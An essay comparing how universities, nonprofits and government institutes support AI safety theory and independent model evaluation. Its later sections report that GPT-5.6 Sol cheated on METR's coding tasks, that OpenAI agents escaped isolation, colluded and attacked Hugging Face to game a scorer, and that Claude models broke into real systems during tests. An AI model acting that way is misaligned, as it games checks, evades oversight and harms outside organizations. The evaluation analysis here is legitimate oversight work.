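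The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research on agent foundations.

One of its questions was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check. Before calculating a distant digit of pi, a sensible person would give each possible digit a probability of 10 percent. Standard probability theory requires giving the correct digit 100 percent, because it already follows from the axioms. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a solution called logical induction. They treated each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices are reasonable if no trader using an efficient algorithm can make unlimited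 profits while risking only a limited loss. The team proved that a program can produce such prices, though far too slowly for practical use.

The problem lies between logic, probability and computer science, so no university department is clearly responsible for it. MIRI could still pay people to work on it, but its donors then had to decide whether the results were any good.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy organized an unusually thorough review of MIRI's research. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. It also consulted four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

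Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper on how proof-checking software can reason about itself. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. They also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which now looks like a serious possibility.

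The student comparison is only limited evidence against MIRI, because Open Philanthropy had asked for a sample weighted towards newer staff, to see what an extra employee might contribute. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. MIRI considered logical induction better than its older work, but no outside academic reviewed it because the team hadn't written it up yet. Still, the advisers' point about supervision is a reason to prefer universities.

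Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. One reason it gave anything was that MIRI was unlikely to get money from traditional sources even if its research turned out to be valuable.

Open Philanthropy (2017) reports that it next gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher, whom it doesn't name, had written a very positive review of logical induction. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI above everyone else. It's uncomfortable that a single review mattered so much, but Open Philanthropy had struggled to find anyone else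 with the right background who was as enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2,652,500 over two years.

MIRI later gave up much of this research. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private by default, and in 2020 it said that its newer research programme had largely failed. Its leaders came to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. At the start of 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, and the agent foundations researchers left that year. A university department would have struggled to change direction so fast. That speed was useful if MIRI's leaders were right about the danger, but its theorists had no tenure to protect them.

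### ARC and a problem without a paper

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another nonprofit, in 2021. Its best-known contribution is a statement of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which it published that December as a long online document.

In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system may contain information that the diamond is gone even though the video looks fine. Researchers could try to train a "reporter" to answer questions using the system's internal information. But another reporter might just give the answers that a person watching the video would believe. If the two give the same answers in every case that people can check, training cannot favour the honest one.

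ARC offered prizes for solutions in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 main prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. None of the proposals solved the problem, but many people had worked on it within a few months of its publication. ARC's freedom to publish in any format was probably an advantage, because a list of failed solutions and an invitation to suggest more would have been awkward as a conference paper.

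It has since moved closer to academic theory. In 2025, it published a conjecture that, roughly, if a circuit has a property that would be an astonishing coincidence if it arose by chance, there is a short explanation for it that a computer can check. A complexity theorist could work on this without being interested in AI.

A nonprofit as small as ARC can lose much of its expertise when its founder leaves, and unlike a university, it has no steady supply of doctoral students who could become successors. Christiano, ARC's founder, left in 2024 for the US government institute, where Transformer describes him as head of safety.

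### CHAI and the off switch

Stuart Russell was already a tenured professor and the co-author of a standard AI textbook when he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave the center about $5.6 million over five years, more than twice as much per year as it gave MIRI at the time.

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student, and three Berkeley professors published *The Off-Switch Game*, a model of a robot that a person may want to turn off. The robot has a plan whose value to the person, u, is uncertain. It can act at once, with expected value E[u], switch itself off, with value 0, or wait for the person to decide. If the person allows the plan exactly when u is positive, waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)], which is never less than either alternative.

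Suppose the plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6, or 3.5 if the person makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. But if the robot is 99 percent sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.8, and waiting is better only if the person makes mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. So the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone only while it is unsure enough about what the person wants.

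The university helped by giving Hadfield-Menell several years to work and three experienced supervisors, and the model was small enough for conference reviewers to check. He now runs his own alignment group at MIT, so the center also trained someone who now trains other researchers.

The simplifications that made the model publishable also left out some of the hardest parts of the problem. Ryan Carey, then at the nonprofit MIRI, provided a needed criticism of this university result. His *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* showed that a robot of this kind may stop deferring if its designers have made a mistake in the set of possible human values it considers.

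Berkeley has also had trouble keeping people, since labs can make better offers even to tenured professors. Anca Dragan, one of the three professors, went on to lead safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, and several CHAI graduates also joined labs.

### FHI and the 308 emails

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project, but it lasted 19 years. Its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), is a detailed account by someone who worked there and admits that it is biased.

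In its early years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognize, and sometimes took on less relevant work to bring in money, such as an EU-funded project on the ethics of human enhancement. The institute published 40 journal papers in about its first 20 months, but AI safety became a major focus only around 2010.

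One of its best-known ideas is the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a very intelligent system won't necessarily be kind. Bostrom set it out in a philosophy journal in 2012. Because the thesis is a conceptual argument, a philosophy faculty was a natural place to develop it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger audience.

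Theorists at FHI and MIRI also worked together, although they had different employers. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong of FHI and three MIRI researchers wrote *Corrigibility*, a paper about systems that let people correct them or turn them off.

By 2018 Open Philanthropy had given the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) £13.3 million, from what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Much of the money was never spent, because the faculty had little capacity to process hires and later stopped them altogether. Sandberg reports that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Senior researchers from other disciplines and people without a conventional academic background were nearly impossible to appoint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and has no degree, would have had little chance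 of being hired.

The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020. Its largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, and Sandberg says it has had great success since. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of a university and a nonprofit, although interest in AI governance also grew quickly in those years. In late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

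Sandberg blames FHI as well as the faculty. He says that FHI invested too little in university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept its informal structure too long as it grew to about 40 people. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* also attributes the closure to decisions by the faculty. But it quotes FHI's own statement and Sandberg's report, so it isn't independent confirmation, and the faculty might describe the same years very differently.

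Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute lacked the job security people associate with the university. The institute deliberately gave them contracts of two or three years and offered extensions to only about 30 percent. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough calls it one of the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world, and short contracts probably helped it take chances on unusual people. But they also meant that the faculty could close the institute by waiting for the contracts to expire.

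MIRI's theorists left in the same year, so neither the university nor the nonprofit kept its theory programme permanently. CHAI survived, perhaps because its founder had tenure in a department that already taught his subject. CHAI is only one case, but a theorist choosing a university should probably care more about the department than about the university's reputation.

### Do academic incentives reward the wrong problems?

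*The role of academia in AI safety* argues that alignment needs more peer-reviewed papers because writing them forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. The author also thinks academia gives researchers feedback and mentors, and warns that alignment research risks building "castles in the air" unless it develops at least one paradigm, a shared way of posing and solving its problems.

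Some commenters strongly disagreed. One argued that the need to publish pushes academics towards work they can do with current systems and subproblems they can solve quickly, when someone should be trying to understand the core difficulties. The same commenter thought academia might solve alignment in 100 years, which is too late if the world needs a solution in 10.

*The Off-Switch Game* supports both sides. It addresses a tractable subproblem and leaves out much of what makes alignment hard. But because it states its assumptions exactly, Carey could show where the argument failed. Critics of a vaguer essay might have argued for years about what it meant.

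Another commenter proposed a compromise in which people outside academia define the problems and academics solve them. ARC's conjecture about circuits fits this well. Mechanistic interpretability fits it less well because, as a sceptic pointed out, company researchers made much of the progress even after the problem was clear. The author replied that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. Universities look much better if interpretability is defined broadly enough to include these methods.

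People also disagree about how to fund academic work. A donor could endow a professorship in AI safety, but one commenter suspected that the university would spend the money on whatever its professors were already doing and put "AGI safety" in the press release. This is only a prediction, but a donor can avoid the risk by funding a particular researcher's project and judging it on its merits. Supporting Russell's center was closer to that than to endowing a professorship before choosing who would hold it.

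### How much do universities contribute already?

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 essay, argues that the people who call alignment neglected are overlooking thousands of academics. Its author, a doctoral student, starts with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then estimates how much of their work is relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

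C is the share of AI research that improves capabilities, and S is the share that addresses short-term safety. CS is the proportion of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the proportion of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term alignment. The author then discounts the result by 80 percent, believing that work from neighbouring fields is much less effective than work aimed directly at the problem.

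The answer depends on how much academics' work is discounted relative to that of dedicated researchers. With invented figures of 95 percent for C, 5 percent for S, and 10 percent for both CS and SL, the relevant share is 1.45 percent, or about 1,300 of 90,000 academics. After the 80 percent discount, they contribute as much as about 260 dedicated researchers. The essay cites a 2019 review that included about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or near effective altruism, so universities would be contributing more than twice as much as that group. But with a 95 percent discount, the academics would count as only 65 researchers. The two groups contribute equally at a discount of just under 92 percent.

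SL matters just as much, because it multiplies both parts of the formula. If making today's systems safer did nothing for long-term alignment, the academic contribution would be zero no matter how many academics there were.

One commenter guessed that the dedicated community does about 70 percent of the work when weighted by value, which would imply a discount of about 96 percent on the invented figures. The commenter reasoned that alignment probably needs focused attention from people who are trying to solve it. The essay's examples give this some support. The essay lists nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, including AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. It also names two ideas from the dedicated community's work in 2019 that its author considers more significant than any of the nine.

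However, one of those two ideas came from Oxford, where Eric Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* at FHI. It argues that advanced AI could be a collection of services instead of a single agent with goals. The essay counts FHI and CHAI as part of the dedicated community, and its rough guess is that perhaps a third of that community's work takes place at universities. It therefore compares people who are trying to solve alignment with people who aren't, and the first group works in both kinds of organization. Even a very large discount wouldn't be a reason not to give a committed theorist a university job.

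### Leaving peer review

The best argument against the nonprofits is that their research gets less outside criticism. Transformer argues that safety researchers who built their own institutions escaped slow journals and the need for credentials, but lost this scrutiny and some of the trust that people give to scientists. It cites a paper that compares research on scheming AI with attempts some 50 years ago to teach apes language. A small group of researchers who share the same worries, and often write papers together, may see what they expect to see.

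David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says people outside academia gave him three reasons for not submitting to machine learning conferences: they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. His list condenses a few conversations, so it may not represent the field.

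The first reason is the weakest, because researchers who talk only to their colleagues can't know which outsider would have spotted a mistake or recognized an old result. An academic co-author could solve the second problem. The third is a real drawback, since revising a paper for reviewers takes weeks that could be spent on the next idea.

The usual defence of skipping peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. That is a good reason not to wait for a journal before reporting how a new model behaves, but a weaker one for theory, since a result like logical induction is as correct now as it was in 2016. Even a theorist who expects dangerous AI very soon can post a paper online immediately and then submit it to a conference. MIRI published logical induction online first, and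 a shorter version later appeared at a peer-reviewed conference on reasoning and knowledge.

Peer review might not provide much scrutiny anyway. Reviewing is unpaid, and so many overworked academics now leave it to ChatGPT that ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned the practice. Unusual theory is even harder to review. Open Philanthropy searched specifically for qualified outsiders to review the self-reasoning paper and struggled to find one.

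The alternatives also have problems. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, offers detailed comments within days, but new members must first earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Open Philanthropy's review drew partly on a small circle, since Dewey had worked at FHI and Christiano had collaborated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy knew about Christiano's collaboration and preferred newer papers partly because of it. Its eight academic reviewers were more independent, and other funders could copy that part of the review by paying specialists to assess a theorist's best results every few years.

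Isolation can also put off potential colleagues. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid of being associated with it. Sandberg says that FHI members began publishing at AI conferences partly because AI researchers doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. A respectable paper can help theorists recruit mathematicians, even if the reviewers' comments aren't useful.

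### University groups and LawZero in 2026

Academics are much less suspicious of the subject now. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" and that universities have no shortage of students. CHAI is still at Berkeley, Krueger works in Montreal, and Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon uses game theory to study how AI agents might cooperate. Public grants such as The Alignment Project's give university theorists another source of money. But most of the new interest is in experiments on language models, and a student interested in agent foundations may still have trouble finding a supervisor.

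Yoshua Bengio, a university professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, launched the most prominent new nonprofit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025. It started with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. Bengio chose a nonprofit to protect the research from commercial and political pressure.

LawZero's main project is "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. It would consider several theories that fit the evidence and give probabilities instead of a single confident answer. It could be used as a guardrail on another AI system, estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that probability is above a set limit. But the theory that predicts harm might be one that Scientist AI currently considers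 unlikely. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and six co-authors looked for cautious mathematical bounds on the risk in such cases.

That paper came out before LawZero existed, when Bengio was working at a university. The theory needed time and good collaborators, which he already had. Turning the theory into a working system takes engineers, computing power and quick hiring, which a nonprofit with $30 million can manage more easily than a computer science department can. It is too early to judge whether LawZero will keep doing theory once it has a system to build.

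Bengio's approach may suit other established professors. They can keep their university posts and students, and direct donations to a separate organization that hires its own staff. If FHI's donors had funded a separate organization in 2018, with Oxford providing only desks and doctoral places, the faculty's hiring freeze would have mattered much less. A younger theorist without tenure can't copy the arrangement, but could do a PhD with a sympathetic supervisor and spend part of each year at a nonprofit.

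## How independent must evaluation be, and of whom?

Anyone with enough mathematics can check a proof, whoever paid for it. A safety test of an unreleased model is much harder to check because only the developer has the model, so readers have to decide how far to trust the people who ran the test.

Developers can gain from reporting low risk, which may avert regulation, or high risk, which brings publicity. A consistent bias would be easier to correct, since readers could double the figures of a lab they knew halved every risk it reported. But because the result a lab prefers can change, readers can only give its figures less weight.

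Outside testers have no product to launch, but they need models, money and experienced staff. They often get these from the developers, or from donors and colleagues who already have strong opinions about AI risk.

### Six ways to depend on someone

An evaluator that depends on a lab's fees may lose its next contract if it reports a bad result. A lab with editorial control can change or block the report. If the lab chooses the tests, the report can be accurate and still omit the most worrying subject. The evaluator's access limits what it can find out. Staff who used to work at the lab, or hope to, may judge it too leniently. If the two sides disagree, legal protection determines whether the evaluator can publish anyway.

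The table gives rough ratings for two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, and for Irregular, a company that builds and helps run hacking tests for AI developers.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Irregular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Good: takes no payment from AI companies, but uses free model access | Unclear: nonprofits can still charge labs fees | Poor: a vendor to a lab whose models it tests |
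| Editorial control | Fair: OpenAI approves posts, but METR reports no changes to its conclusions | Unclear | Unclear |
| Choice of tests | Good for its own coding tasks, poor for its inquiry at OpenAI | Good: known for its own tests of scheming | Fair: builds scenarios, while the lab can write the instructions |
| Access | Fair: models without guardrails, but little view of training | Fair: some models only with restrictions | Fair: models with reduced safeguards |
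| Staff ties | Poor: several people from frontier labs | Unclear | Unclear |
| Legal protection | Poor: OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions | Unclear | Unclear |

METR gets more bad marks than the others partly because it has published so much about its terms. An evaluator that disclosed nothing would get fewer bad marks, even though it would deserve less trust.

METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, according to Transformer. METR has also hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, which are all in the effective altruism network. People who have built frontier models know where to look for problems, so a ban on hiring them would make METR less competent. The ties to donors deserve as much attention as the ties to labs. Donors who give because they fear an AI catastrophe may believe alarming results more readily than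 reassuring ones, so an evaluator with no ties to labs could still feel some pressure over what it finds.

Evaluators' access to models varies from lab to lab. According to a comment in a forum discussion, in mid-2026 Apollo had no access to a version of Anthropic's Fable without the model's restrictions on AI research. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety measures. Evaluators need that version to learn what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

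### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final model, the version without guardrails, the model's unedited written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR's best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR records how reliably the model finishes each one and estimates the time horizon from those results.

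METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40 percent and its horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 percent and the horizon is well above 16 hours. Leaving out the four attempts that involved cheating gives 67 percent, but that estimate is based on only six tasks.

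METR's real results followed the same pattern.

| How METR scored cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, which mostly reflects how little could be measured with the remaining tasks. Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement.

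METR published both the low and high figures for Sol, along with its reasons for distrusting them, instead of the single number that readers of its time-horizon chart expect. OpenAI could have used either figure. The low one puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, which would reassure a worried regulator, while the high one would have made headlines.

METR still had to assess the danger after its own measurement failed. It judged that Sol wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible, and that its abilities weren't far beyond those of the best existing models. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer.

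METR was also reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch something worse. By the same argument, a better-behaved successor could be more worrying, since it might only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that ordinary pre-release tests can't settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The two had an informal understanding that the review was only to check for confidential information, and METR reports that the review didn't change the post's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It disclosed the same approval requirement in an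 earlier post on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The Sol evaluation shows that an evaluator working on these terms can publish its uncertainty even when that is awkward. An informal understanding would have come under far more strain if the evaluator had found Sol too dangerous to release.

### Six days at OpenAI

An inquiry into an accident requires more of a company than a routine test does. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so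 they could fool it.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was working for METR on contract. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on site. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all.

Without the later visits, the investigators would have had to rely on a sample of transcripts chosen by OpenAI, the company under investigation. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. By the end they had about 1,300, most of them found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board.

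They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't put it back in the same situation and change one thing at a time to see what set off the behaviour. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers' access to the internal model.

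OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark itself had contributed. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

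The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation excluded the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) refers readers to OpenAI's own 37-page report for the events before and after that period. The investigators hadn't seen that report before it came out, and checking it wasn't part of their job. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but mostly has to rely on OpenAI for information about the company's own actions.

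OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had made any important removals that the text didn't disclose. They stated that it had not. This is a clever safeguard, because a reader would notice if the statement were missing or worded differently. OpenAI (2026) had also announced in July that the outside investigators would publish their terms, scope and findings, so suppressing the report would have been embarrassing.

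Any investigator who depends on invitations from companies faces another pressure that is harder to remove by contract. A damaging report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in after the next accident. Wijk and colleagues knew this and admit that it affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

Commenters on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* were much harsher about OpenAI's terms. One wrote that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent, and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Another thought the investigators should have withdrawn if they couldn't see how the agents' plans began. Others replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return for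 more data, and that a limited outside report was much better than the company's version alone.

Publishing was probably right. Withdrawing would have exposed OpenAI's terms but left the public without the outsiders' evidence. Still, an evaluator that accepts any terms has little to bargain with, and METR could reasonably insist on testing the main model next time.

The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They didn't have time to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so they gave much of the analysis to copies of Sol. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it described an attacker's deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. In future, having a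 rival company's model or an open-weight one repeat part of the analysis would be a fairly cheap check, if the developer allowed its data to be sent to that model.

### When the outside tester makes the mistake

Outside testing can also fail because the tester, or the lab that hired it, doesn't run the test safely. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests that Claude models took in an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have internet access, and in three incidents they broke into the systems of real organizations.

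The earliest incidents date from April. Neither company noticed until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached before publishing hadn't noticed either.

Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that models under test had reached outside companies' systems, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that both it and its partner could have checked the connections beforehand and watched the tests more closely. A lab that hands over a model without its usual safeguards has good reason to check where the model will run, even if a contractor set up the machines.

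Testers called "third-party" differ in how independent they are. Anthropic writes that its outside partners provide independent assessments, and also calls such companies vendors. A vendor may do excellent technical work, but its customer is the company whose model it is testing. METR doesn't have that conflict, but that doesn't mean it could run a dangerous hacking test securely.

Poorly built tests also give misleading results. In one incident, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. Its performance there is poor evidence of the skill the test was supposed to measure. Some tasks in ExploitGym turned out to be impossible, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks. Testers therefore need to confirm that a task is solvable before they run thousands of agents on it.

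A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out what the company now asks of anyone testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out, under close supervision. Their instructions should tell the model what it may not do rather than only describe the environment, because the description may turn out to be false. Someone also needs to be available to respond when an automatic monitor stops a run.

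These precautions are sensible, and even a state institute needs them, since UK AISI reported an incident in its own testing in August. But they are expensive for a small nonprofit, and they give the developer more control over the tester. For example, Anthropic will now help decide whether a test of an unreleased model can use the internet. A lab that disliked an evaluator could reject it as insecure, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason. It would be better if an organization that no lab controls certified testers' security.

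Anthropic's own account of the incidents also changed. On 30 July, the company considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By 31 August, it attributed them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models had reasoned their way past evidence that the systems were real, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting itself in public, but readers had the account more flattering to its models for a month, and an outside review could have challenged it earlier.

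### Remedies, and how far they have got

How independent a test must be depends on who will rely on it. An engineer looking for bugs before a launch can use a contractor, because the lab gains nothing by fooling itself. Researchers comparing models need a tester who chooses the tasks and publishes every result. If a government or court will act on the finding, the tester also needs rights that the developer can't withdraw.

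METR wants companies to keep systematic records of AI misbehaviour and to investigate the most serious cases in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would ideally have independent researchers do this, or at least review the companies' work. This would cover the questions about training and motives that OpenAI's terms left out, but only if companies agreed.

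Embedding evaluators in labs would give them the most access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and internal use, where METR says the hardest questions about hidden misbehaviour arise. They could also ask staff how a dataset was put together, as the investigators did during their six days at OpenAI.

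Embedding evaluators in a lab gives them more access but can make them less independent. People who spend a year in a lab's offices make friends there and may come to want a job there. The lab may also be able to send them home or delete their findings. Embedded evaluators should ask for a fixed term that the lab can't shorten and a right to publish that the lab can restrict only narrowly, to protect trade secrets.

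On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so it does not protect an auditor if a company changes its mind.

State law could be stronger. California's remedy is a registry of auditors, and Illinois's is mandatory audits from 2028. A registry can exclude auditors who lack the necessary skill or security, but it doesn't give those listed access to a lab. Mandatory audits prevent labs from going unaudited, but they will be much less useful if each lab can choose and pay its own auditor, because lenient firms will keep clients more easily. Combining the two approaches would help. A regulator could assign auditors from a registry and pay them from a fund to which all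 the labs contribute.

Published standards for evaluators would be cheaper and quicker than either law. METR already discloses, in its notes on independence, who approved the text and what the developer could have blocked. A standard could require every evaluator to do the same and to list anything they requested but didn't receive. An evaluator's contract with the lab may currently determine whether it can complain publicly about missing access. One METR employee, writing informally, guessed that METR would usually mention missing access in its report on the model, and would go to the government if the missing access meant it couldn't rule out an imminent catastrophe.

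Most of these remedies were still promises in early October 2026. The pledges to embed evaluators and the White House accord were only weeks old, and the Illinois audits were more than a year away. METR's review of the Claude incidents was under discussion on 30 July and still only planned on 31 August. By then, Anthropic had resumed outside hacking tests under its new rules. The proposed terms are better in one respect than those METR accepted at OpenAI, because they would let METR run the models involved as well as read all the transcripts.

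## Which safety research are government institutes placed to do?

A lab can turn away a private evaluator, but a government could require the lab to cooperate. Britain and the United States have not given their AI institutes that power, so the institutes depend on agreements with the companies. European Union law does provide for access.

### Three public bodies

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023. No statute establishes it or requires companies to give it their models. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, ministers say it works on AI risks with serious security implications, such as cyber misuse and chemical or biological dangers. The institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. That is twice McAleese's 2025 estimate for all government bodies, although he may not have counted everyone the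 institute calls technical.

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million.

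The EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission created in 2024, is more a regulator than a research institute. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or through independent experts. It can do this if a company's documents don't show whether the company is complying, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. A company that refuses access or breaks the Act's other rules for these models faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

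| | UK AISI | CAISI and its successor | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Government decision | Government decision | Commission decision and the AI Act |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Small, with no permanent head in November 2026 | More than 125 of all kinds in 2025 |
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million | Part of the EU budget |
| Access to closed models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory if the Commission opens an evaluation |
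| Main publications | Test results, papers and software | Model tests, until it stopped publishing in 2026 | Guidance and a code of practice |

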